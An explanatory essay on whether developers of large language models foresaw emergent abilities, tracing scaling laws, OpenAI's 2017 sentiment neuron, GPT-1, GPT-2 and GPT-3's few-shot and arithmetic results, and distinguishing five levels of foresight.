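# Whether the developers of large language models foresaw few-shot learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and instruction following

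## Scaling, loss and what it means to foresee an ability

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found that models trained on little else could judge whether a review was favourable, pick up a new task from a handful of examples and work through a problem in written steps. With some further training, they could also follow plain-language requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT rely on these abilities. The developers had good reason to think that larger models would be better, and some of them said so in print. Whether they also foresaw these particular abilities depends largely on what counts as foreseeing.

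### Next-word prediction and the loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 44%, "the" at 33%, "your" at 15% and "that" at 8%. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

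Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe training as a loop. The model predicts the next word at each position in a large body of text, and gradient descent reduces the error by shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is the next word in the text. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining.

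Predicting words can teach a model other things, according to the textbook, because many sentences are hard to complete without some knowledge. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires a little arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about literature. This is a decent argument that a model will learn something beyond grammar, but it doesn't show which things a given model will learn, or in what order.

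The loss is the average error of these predictions. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take its natural logarithm and change the sign; then average over all T tokens of a test text:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(correct token)

If the text above continues with "all", the error at that point is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats. If it continues with "that", the error is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53 nats. Perplexity, e to the power L, expresses the loss in a form that is perhaps easier to picture. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, which means the model's uncertainty is, on average, that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

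The loss cannot fall to zero, because real text is never wholly predictable, and nobody knows exactly where the floor lies. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, lists the unknown floor as one weakness of the measure. Another is that the figures depend on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens. The blogger thezvi makes the same complaint in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's recent figures, a little below 1, come from its internal computer code, so readers cannot compare them with the figures of 2 or 3 that older papers give for web pages.

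### Prompting and fine-tuning

There are two ways to get a pretrained model to do a task. The first is to write a prompt, a text for the model to continue, so that a good continuation completes the task. For example, Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentiment of a sentence by giving the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The prompt may only describe the task (zero-shot) or also include a few worked examples (few-shot). In both cases, the prompt changes the activity inside the network but not its parameters. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a new task better because of what is in the prompt.

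Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's parameters. In instruction tuning, for example, developers take a model trained only to predict text and train it further on requests paired with suitable responses. Without this training, a model may answer a question, but it may also continue with more questions, because lists of questions are fairly common in its training text.

The difference matters for any claim of foresight because if a prompt alone brings out an ability, pretraining must already have produced most of it, whether or not anyone had looked for it. In support of this, the textbook reports that worked examples in a prompt can help even when their answers are wrong, which suggests that they mainly show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it might uncover an existing ability or build a new one.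 Elicitation is the search for whatever prompt, training or tool brings out an ability that a model can already support.

### The scaling law of 2020

In January 2020 a team mostly at OpenAI gave developers a way to calculate the loss of a model before training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a long series of models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, leaving out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. When a model has ample text and trains until it stops improving, its loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

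L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Their fit gives α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters. N_c depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent α matters more because it determines how much the loss falls as the model gets larger.

For a model with one billion parameters, N_c / N is 88,000, and the formula gives a loss of 88,000 to the power 0.076, or about 2.38 nats, a perplexity of nearly 11. With ten billion parameters, the ratio falls to 8,800 and the loss to about 1.99, a perplexity of a little over 7. Any tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by the same 16%, since 10 to the power −0.076 is 0.84, and doubling them cuts it by about 5%. By the same formula, halving the loss would take a model about nine thousand times as large.

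The team found similar laws for the amount of text and for computation. Ten times the text cuts the loss by about 20% when text is the bottleneck, and ten times the computation, used efficiently, cuts it by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. As models trained on the Reddit links improved on that text, they also improved on books and Wikipedia, where their loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, so the law held beyond one test set.

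Still, the law is a curve fitted to data, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. They also knew that the trend could not continue indefinitely. Their equations for text and for computation contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, which they took as a sign that the laws fail at or before that point. The ten-billion-parameter figure above is also an extrapolation, well past the largest model they trained.

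The paper also forecasts that larger language models "will perform better" than the models of the day and learn from fewer examples. "Perform" here refers to the loss, and the paper leaves open whether a lower loss would bring better results on tasks that people care about. It notes that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements" and compares the loss to the size of an economy, which may grow steadily without the growth curve showing which inventions lie behind it. Similarly, a smooth fall in loss might hide what seem to be qualitative changes in a model's abilities.

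Two years later, a group at the AI company Anthropic that included Kaplan developed this caution into a thesis. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that the loss is predictable while specific abilities are not, and that both can be true because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. They compared this to weather, where one can know the average for a season without knowing what a particular day will be like.

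As a hypothetical example, suppose that one token in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model cuts the loss on these tokens from 5 nats, which is very poor, to 0.1, which is nearly perfect. The average loss drops by about 0.00005. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between otherwise identical training runs at about 0.02, some four hundred times as much, so a model could learn to add without a noticeable change in the loss curve.

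It is less clear why larger models learn rare skills, though there is now at least one worked-out candidate explanation. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, Huang and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks at varying frequencies. Only the larger models reliably learned the rare tasks. In a small model, training on common material keeps changing the parameters and erases what the model has just learned from a rare example. Once a large model has learned the common material well, further training on it changes the parameters less, so the model retains some of what it learned from a rare example until the next one appears. If this is right, whether a model acquires a skill depends on both the model's size and how often the skill appears in the training text. To forecast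 a particular ability, a developer in 2019 would have needed to know both and have a theory connecting them.

A second gap between loss and ability opens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls the loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But the pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its parameters are adjusted according to how each attempt scores. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives figures from the same article. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet they score 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o3. For most of the period from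 2017 to 2022 this gap was narrower, because pretraining was nearly all the training most models had. Even then, a prompt could change what a model did without changing its loss.

### Five levels of foresight

"We expected this" can mean several things, and people who disagree about whether developers foresaw an ability often have different meanings in mind. This section distinguishes five, using addition as the example.

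| Level | What one foresees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | That models will improve | "Larger models will make fewer errors." |
| Kind | The general sort of ability | "Models will begin to handle numbers." |
| Specific ability | The particular task | "A model will add two three-digit numbers." |
| Threshold | The scale at which it appears | "It will do so somewhere above 13 billion parameters." |
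| Method | The technique that brings it out | "It will do so if the prompt has it write out each carried digit." |

The forecast by Kaplan and colleagues belongs in the first row. It was a good forecast, with a precise formula for the loss, but they did not predict any specific ability. The scaling laws let developers predict how far the loss would fall, which does not prove that they knew what abilities were coming.

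The threshold row shows how little help that number was. By the account of Ganguli and colleagues, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. Between those last two sizes the 2020 formula gives a fall in loss of about 18%, and nothing in the formula marks that stretch as special. (Researchers dispute how far such jumps, often called emergent abilities, come from the way one scores the answers.)

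Method seems to be the level people forget most easily. As OpenAI points out, writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, drastically raises a model's ability but does not lower its perplexity. So a developer who forecast the loss perfectly, and even listed the tasks a model could in principle do, might still have missed the technique that made it do them.

A forecast can reach one of these levels without having passed those below it. OpenAI's article of 2026 forecasts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70, but its author adds that he does not know what they will be. The article therefore gives a threshold but not the kind of ability. It is also common to foresee the kind but not the threshold. For example, one can be confident that models will some day write working programs and have no idea whether it will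 take ten times the computation or ten thousand times.

### Weighing the evidence

Much of what developers wrote about their expectations appears in the introductions of research papers, which is weaker evidence than it looks because researchers can write an introduction after seeing the results. A hypothesis printed there may be years older than the experiment or may date from the week of submission, and readers cannot tell which from the paper alone. The word "predict" can also mislead. Kaplan and colleagues "predict" that loss should fall as a power of computation with an exponent of 0.054, in excellent agreement with the 0.050 they measured, but they derived the first number from their other fits and reported both in the same paper. Scientists normally use the word this way, and the comparison is a real check on whether the equations are consistent, but it is not a forecast of something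 that had yet to happen.

A dated forecast is much better evidence, because nobody can write one after the result. But it has to be specific enough to fail, and a forecast of "transformative capabilities" might not be, since a generous judge could find some at almost any loss. It also has to be published before the forecaster knows the result, and laboratories see what their models can do months before anyone else does. The graph in OpenAI's article already included an internal model beyond its latest release, as thezvi observes, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the forecast is based on extrapolation and how much on what the company had already seen.

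Interviews and recollections come last. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias, and a founder or chief scientist also has professional reasons to remember it that way. A recollection of surprise therefore deserves somewhat more trust than a recollection of foresight. When OpenAI's chief scientist writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss, the admission runs against the usual bias. But the chief scientist also has an interest in saying so, because the article argues for common limits on development, and that argument is stronger if new abilities arrive without warning. There is some outside support, since thezvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A claim that sweeping is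 hard to prove, but a single earlier document containing such a prediction would refute it.

The lack of such a document is only limited evidence that nobody inside the company had a forecast, because companies do not publish everything they expect. OpenAI hesitated before it released its loss figures in 2026 because they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. An internal forecast of what the next model could do would have been at least as sensitive in 2019.

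## The sentiment unit found in a model trained on product reviews

The earliest of these abilities to appear was judging whether a text's sentiment is favourable or unfavourable. In April 2017 three researchers at OpenAI described a language model that had learned to do this from product reviews, although it was trained only to predict the next character. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI had published its hopes for such models the year before, and the researchers stated what surprised them as soon as they had the result. They also offered a conjecture that others could test.

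### What the researchers were hoping for

By 2017 researchers were familiar with the idea that a network might learn something useful as a by-product of prediction. Many language programs already relied on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A simple model learns them from which words occur together. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained a network on plain text and then fine-tuned it to classify documents, which worked better than starting from random parameters. Attempts to train one general network and use its internal state for many tasks had been less successful. The best-known method, skip-thought vectors, learned from novels and usually performed worse than networks trained directly on the task.

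Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, suspected that such models were too small and that novels have little in common with reviews of consumer goods. They therefore targeted sentiment and trained on Amazon reviews. They must have chosen the reviews before the month-long training run, so they were clearly hoping for a good representation of sentiment, even if they wrote this reasoning down afterwards. They were not confident of getting one, writing that it was "not immediately clear" that predicting single characters would teach a network any high-level concept.

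Two earlier documents express the same hope more generally. OpenAI's *Generative models*, a post from June 2016, argues that a network with far fewer parameters than training data has to find the regularities in the data, and that such networks might in the long run learn "the natural features of a dataset". Sutskever's slides, *Recent Progress in Generative Modeling*, seem to date from the same year. They list "Really good feature learning" and "Transfer learning" (reusing on one task what a model learned on another) as speculative applications, separate from those that good generative models would "definitely" make possible. Both documents are mainly about images, and neither mentions sentiment.

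### Training the network and reading its state

The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It processed text one byte at a time (in English, a byte is usually one character). After each byte, it updated 4,096 numbers, called units, which acted as its memory of the text so far. It used these numbers to compute a probability for every possible next byte.

The training text was 82 million reviews written between 1996 and 2014, totalling about 38 billion bytes. Radford and colleagues trained the network on it in a single pass, which took about a month on four graphics processors. The network had about one parameter per review, or one for every 460 bytes of text, so it could not simply have memorised the reviews. It reached a loss of 1.12 bits (about 0.78 nats) per byte, which is not comparable with losses per token.

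To test for sentiment, the team froze the network, gave it a sentence and recorded the values h of all 4,096 units after the last character. They then fitted a logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is, to sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁h₁ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆))

The labels served only to set the weights w and the constant b. The network's parameters stay fixed and its predictions go unused, so this is neither fine-tuning nor prompting. A classifier like this can only add up evidence, so if it does well, the network must already represent sentiment in an accessible form.

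The model reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The previous best, an ensemble of 30 models, had reached 90.2%. It also needed far fewer labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the post that announced the work, the model matched an earlier convolutional network with 11 labelled sentences and the previous best system with 232. Both earlier systems had trained on all 6,920 labelled sentences.

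The network did less well on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews, which concern businesses rather than products, it scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only words and short phrases. Increasing the number of labelled examples from about ten to the full set of hundreds of thousands raised its score by little more than one percentage point. The network was also poor at judging whether two descriptions of images or videos had similar meanings. These results fit the team's suspicion that what a model learns depends heavily on the text it trains on.

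### The single unit

The team fitted the classifier with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, times a constant, to the error being minimized and so pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. They found that surprisingly few units kept nonzero weights, and that one of these tracked sentiment almost by itself. On longer film reviews from IMDB, classifying each review by whether this unit's value was above or below a threshold gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

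The value of the unit shifts sharply after words such as "best" or "horrendous", and often again at the end of a sentence. To test whether the network used the unit, the team had the model generate reviews with the unit held at +1 or −1 throughout. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced lines such as "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since some of the negative reviews included praise, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training text. Still, because changing the unit changed the text, this is stronger evidence that the network used the unit than the classifier's accuracy, which could be high even if the unit correlated with sentiment but played no part in prediction.

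Tracking sentiment can help a network predict the next words of a review, because a review that opens with a complaint will probably contain more complaints. Radford and colleagues thought this was a likely reason their network had learned to track sentiment, but they considered it an open question why the concept had ended up in such a clean and separate form.

In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the team were "very surprised", both that the model had learned an interpretable feature and that predicting characters had led it to the concept of sentiment. The surprise about sentiment is a little odd, since the training text was chosen for the sake of sentiment, though people can aim at a result and still be surprised to get it. The surprise about interpretability is easier to understand from the 2016 documents. Sutskever's slides call disentangled representations, in which separate parts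 of the network stand for separate features of the data, the "holy grail" of the field. They present InfoGAN, a method for obtaining them that adds a special constraint to training, whereas the 2017 model learned an interpretable feature without one. OpenAI made the statement at the time of the result, so hindsight had little chance to distort it, although a surprising discovery also makes a more appealing announcement.

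Readable units had been found before, however. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained much smaller LSTMs to predict the characters of *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. They found one unit that counted down the length of a line, others that switched on inside quotation marks or brackets, and one that grew stronger as code was more deeply indented. The quotation unit kept working for about 230 characters, although training could only link events up to 100 characters apart.

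Radford and colleagues cited this work and described their own unit as in many ways a scaled-up example of the same thing. Their discovery was probably less predictable than that description suggests. A network can detect a quotation from the characters that open and close it, but it has to combine evidence from many words to detect that a review is hostile. Someone who knew the 2015 results could reasonably have expected more readable units in larger networks, but would have had little reason to predict one for sentiment.

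### How much the unit held

Later work supports the finding but weakens the claim that one unit held nearly all the sentiment information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained a similar network from scratch and again found a strongly predictive sentiment unit. They then took the parameters OpenAI had released and refitted the classifier with and without the unit.

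| Units available to the classifier | Stanford sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit made almost no difference. A random selection of 100 units usually did better on the Stanford sentences than the sentiment unit alone. So the network stored much of the same information elsewhere, and the original comparison could not reveal this because it never left the unit out. (Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier, so their result does not conflict with the experiment in which fixing it changed the generated text.)

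They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence reduced accuracy with all the units from about 92% to 52%, barely better than guessing. Reading the state after the last character evidently gives the end of the text too much influence. "Discovering the concept of sentiment" is therefore a generous description of what the network, or at least this way of reading it, achieved.

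In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in transformers, which had by then replaced LSTMs. One method subtracted a model's average internal state on negative words from its average on positive words to get a direction. Several other methods gave nearly the same direction. Removing this direction from a model classifying the Stanford sentences without any examples eliminated 76% of its advantage over guessing. Pushing the state along the direction made a model's continuations of a glowing review steadily more negative, much as fixing the unit's value had done in 2017. But the direction was spread over many units. Tracking sentiment seems to be common among text predictors, while keeping it in a single unit may be peculiar to LSTMs. Radford and colleagues had raised this possibility because an LSTM updates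 each unit of its memory separately.

### The conjecture and GPT-1

OpenAI also wrote in the 2017 announcement that the phenomenon was probably "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict the next step of their input. It suggested, for example, that a network trained to predict the next frame of many videos might learn to represent objects, scenes and actions. The word "certain" allows exceptions, which would make the conjecture hard to refute, but it is a dated prediction that extends well beyond reviews.

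The team also expected gains from larger and better-designed models. The first evidence came in December 2017 with OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*, which describes LSTMs with almost 20,000 units. These had about as many parameters as ordinary LSTMs because most of the possible connections were left out. Their error on the IMDB reviews was 5.01%, compared with 7.12% for the April network and the previous record of 5.91%. Because the parameter counts were similar, this result supports the forecast about design more than the one about size.

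The more important test came in June 2018 with the model now known as GPT-1. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the approach followed from the sentiment work and was meant to test whether one pretrained model could do well on many different tasks. The model was a transformer, a network that at each position can draw directly on all earlier tokens within a fixed window instead of compressing them into a running memory. OpenAI trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task. It set new records on 9 of 12 datasets.

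Sentiment was not among the nine tasks on which the fine-tuned model set a record. It scored 91.3% on the Stanford sentences, behind the sparse LSTM's 93.2%. In 2017, Radford and colleagues had called it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. Yet pretraining on books raised the transformer's score from 84.0% to 91.3%. The remark was too pessimistic about how far sentiment would transfer from fiction to reviews, though it was not exactly wrong, since fine-tuning changes the model and the score still fell short of the record.

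Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, also tested the model with no fine-tuning at all. Their hypothesis was that a language model learns to perform many tasks because doing so improves its predictions. If so, one should be able to get the answers from the predictions themselves, and they devised a way to do this for each of four tasks:

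- For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or to "negative" as the next word.
- For grammar, they took the average log-probability of the tokens in a sentence and called the sentence acceptable if it was above a threshold.
- For multiple-choice questions about a passage, they picked the answer with the highest average log-probability given the passage and the question.
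- For ambiguous pronouns, they substituted each possible referent in turn and chose the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

Accuracy on the sentiment test was about 80%, comparable to that of older systems trained on labelled data. This was well below the 91.8% achieved in 2017, but the method needed no labelled examples and no access to the network's internal state. The question-answering scores were much weaker, and a simple program that matched words between passage and question still did better.

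The team ran all four tests repeatedly during pretraining, and the scores rose steadily. Networks with random parameters did no better than chance, so the ability came from training rather than from the scoring method. An LSTM gave more erratic results on the same tests, which the team took as a sign that the transformer's design helps. OpenAI also observed that better language modelling went along with better results on the tasks, which was early evidence of a link between loss and ability, though only from a handful of tasks.

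### Which levels of foresight were met

OpenAI foresaw the direction and, roughly, the kind of ability. The 2016 documents predate the result and mention feature learning and transfer, though one presents them as speculation and the other as a long-term prospect. The 2017 conjecture is better evidence because it preceded GPT-1 by fourteen months and extended the claim to other large predictors. The four tests support the conjecture reasonably well for text, though question answering is the weakest case.

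Whether Radford and colleagues foresaw this specific ability is harder to judge. They chose both the task and the training text, so they can't have been astonished that the network represented sentiment somewhere, but aiming for an ability falls short of predicting it. They made no written forecast of the accuracy or of how few labels they would need, and they were surprised to find sentiment in a single unit. By the time of GPT-1, sentiment was a known target, but neither the 2017 paper nor its announcement mentions grammar or ambiguous pronouns.

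The 2017 paper refers to "sufficient amounts" of capacity, data and computation but doesn't say how much is sufficient. The team chose the network by comparing smaller candidates and seeing what they could train in the time available.

Fitting a simple classifier to a network's internal state was already standard practice, so the team knew in advance how they would look for sentiment. Their suggestions for future work in April 2017 include longer memory, broader training text and video, but not getting the answer from the model's own next word. Yet the model could already generate text, and a test like the one with "very" would have taken little effort.

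## Zero-shot and few-shot learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2018 OpenAI used GPT-1's own predictions to perform four tasks, with a different trick for each. Its February 2019 paper on the next model, GPT-2, gave a general argument for why a text predictor should be able to perform tasks at all. GPT-3, the model that made few-shot learning widely known, followed in May 2020, so researchers had put their expectations in writing more than a year before the main result.

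### The argument in the GPT-2 paper

Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that the best language systems were narrow experts, each trained on a dataset for a single task, and that they broke easily when the input changed a little. Training one model on many tasks might help, but the two most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and training objective. A model usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and if it needs as many tasks to generalise across tasks, people could hardly build the datasets fast enough.

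"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 GPT-2 paper, describes learning one task as estimating p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system has to do different things with the same input, such as translating or summarising an article, so it has to estimate p(output | input, task). Earlier researchers had often built the task into the network, for example with a separate component for each task. But one can also write the task in words, so that a translation example becomes a single piece of text made up of "translate to french", the English sentence and the French sentence. McCann and colleagues trained one model on ten tasks in this format in 2018.

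Once the task, the input and the output form one text, a language model trained on it is also learning the task:

- Language modelling minimises −Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over every token.
- Supervised training minimises the same sum over the output tokens only.

A model that gives the true probability for every token minimises both sums. The best possible text predictor would therefore also perform every task that occurs in the text as well as possible.

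This argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but no real model is one. Radford and colleagues wrote that the problem becomes whether a model can be trained to that point in practice. In preliminary experiments on neatly formatted tasks, large enough models did learn this way, though much more slowly than with supervision. Ordinary web pages are messier, because people rarely label a translation as a task.

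GPT-2's training text contains accidental demonstrations of tasks such as translation. The paper lists several, including one in which a speaker named Burr says he hates the word "perfume" but finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. A model that has learned to translate when it sees "in French" will predict the next word better. Radford and colleagues speculated that a model with "sufficient capacity" would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in a text, because this helps it predict what comes next.

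The speculation appears in the same paper as the results, so by itself it can't prove that the team held this view before testing GPT-2. The choice of training text is some evidence that they did. To avoid assumptions about which tasks the model would face, the team gathered about 8 million varied web pages rather than text suited to one task, such as the product reviews OpenAI had used earlier. They also say they were inspired by a 2018 model by Liu and colleagues, which was trained to write Wikipedia articles and had also learned to translate names between languages.

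### What GPT-2 could do

Radford and colleagues trained four models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2. They tested the models on a range of tasks without fine-tuning.

OpenAI tested GPT-2's reading comprehension on CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents. The prompt contained the document, the conversation so far and "A:", and the model continued with an answer. GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. It did at least as well as three of four earlier systems, without the more than 127,000 questions and answers they were trained on. People score about 89. The researchers noticed that GPT-2 often used crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

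To get a summary from GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article. The abbreviation means "too long; didn't read", and internet users often write it before a summary. The results were poor. On a score based on overlap with human summaries, GPT-2 got 21.4, while three sentences picked at random from the article got 21.0 and the first three sentences got 31.6. Without the cue, GPT-2's score fell by 6.4 points, to 15.0. That drop is probably more important than the score itself, because a few characters of ordinary text had changed which task the model was doing.

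The translation prompt contained several example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation, out of 100) when translating into French, slightly worse than translating word by word with a bilingual dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, which beat several systems trained without paired translations, though the best of those had reached 33.5.

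The team wrote that the translation result surprised them, since they had deliberately removed non-English pages. When they checked, they found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. Earlier systems of this sort had typically used about 500 times as much French. The team had expected a model to learn tasks from scattered demonstrations, and their own examples of such demonstrations are snippets of French, so they were surprised only that so few were enough.

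OpenAI's researchers also asked GPT-2 factual questions after showing it sample questions with answers. It got 4.1% right, about five times as many as the smallest model, which did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question.

The translation and factual-question prompts that OpenAI used in 2019 contained worked examples, so they would now be called few-shot prompts. The paper calls all its tests zero-shot because no parameters changed. The team used the examples only to show the model what kind of answer they wanted, and they did not compare scores with and without them. They wrote that, in practical terms, GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able".

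### The hypothesis behind GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and described it as the inner of two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining slowly gives the model a broad set of skills, which the model uses in the inner loop to adapt to the task in the prompt as it reads it. They also distinguished one-shot prompts, which contain a single worked example, from zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Their few-shot prompts held as many examples as fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

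"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave two reasons why larger models might be better at in-context learning. OpenAI's earlier research on scaling laws had shown that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks". In-context learning also requires a model to store many skills in its parameters, and larger models have more room for them. The paper concluded that it was "plausible that in-context learning abilities might show similarly strong gains with scale".

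The words "plausible" and "might" make this a cautious forecast, and there was reason for caution. By 2020 GPT-2's score on CoQA was more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system, and Brown and colleagues called its results far inferior to fine-tuning. Bisk and colleagues read the trend differently. That spring they pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had raised accuracy by only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

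Again the hypothesis and the results appeared together. But OpenAI had to commit to a very expensive training run before it could know the outcome. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier model of its type. When the team discovered that a bug had left some test material in the training text, they could not afford to train the model again. Spending this much suggests that they expected something worthwhile. It doesn't show that they expected better few-shot learning in particular, since the scaling law already predicted a lower loss, and results from smaller models may also have encouraged them.

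Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. This range of sizes made the experiment a good test of whether larger models are better at learning from a prompt. If they are, adding examples should help them more than it helps small models.

### How much the examples helped

On average, examples in the prompt helped larger GPT-3 models more than smaller ones. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, the average score with no examples rose from 40.6 for the smallest model to 58.2 for the largest. With 32 examples per task, it rose from 50.2 to 73.2. The benefit of the examples thus grew from about 10 points to 15, though not steadily. Brown and colleagues found the same general pattern across 42 benchmarks, and thought it perhaps suggested that larger models are better at learning from context.

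The "perhaps" is warranted, because the gap can widen for a simpler reason. A small model that scores near zero with or without examples can only have a small gap. The gap can also shrink once a model does well without examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, examples added almost 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model but only 7 for the largest, which already answered 64% correctly without them.

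LAMBADA shows more clearly what the examples do. Many words can follow a passage, but the test accepts only the one that ends it, and nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last. Brown and colleagues turned each passage into a sentence with a blank to fill, and put several completed ones in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 76.2% without examples and 68.0% for the previous best system. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. A single example also lowered accuracy, perhaps because the models needed several to recognise the pattern. With several examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the previous record, set by a model with 17 billion parameters. Bisk and colleagues had therefore based their pessimistic conclusion on a test where a better prompt improved accuracy more than a sixfold increase in model size.

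Other scores also rose a long way. On CoQA GPT-3 reached 81.5 F1 with no examples and 85.0 with several, where GPT-2 had managed 55. From French to English it scored 21.2 BLEU from an instruction alone, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64. (This time the team had kept other languages in, and they made up 7% of the words.)

It is less clear whether GPT-3 learned anything new from its prompts. Brown and colleagues wrote that it might be learning tasks from scratch or recognising tasks it had seen in training, and that the answer probably varied from task to task. A page of sentence pairs is too little to learn French from, so its ability to translate must have come from pretraining. The best candidates for real learning are artificial puzzles. In one, the model had to recover a word with random punctuation or spaces inserted between its letters. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples,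 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. In another, the prompt defined an invented word, such as "Gigamuru" for a musical instrument, and GPT-3 used the word sensibly in a sentence. Even these results are not conclusive, because similar puzzles probably exist on the web.

### Arithmetic

The most abrupt gains were in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues wrote ten sets of 2,000 problems in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exactly correct answers. These are the scores for adding two numbers below 100:

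| Parameters | No example | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 0.7% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 0.7% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5% | 19.6% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

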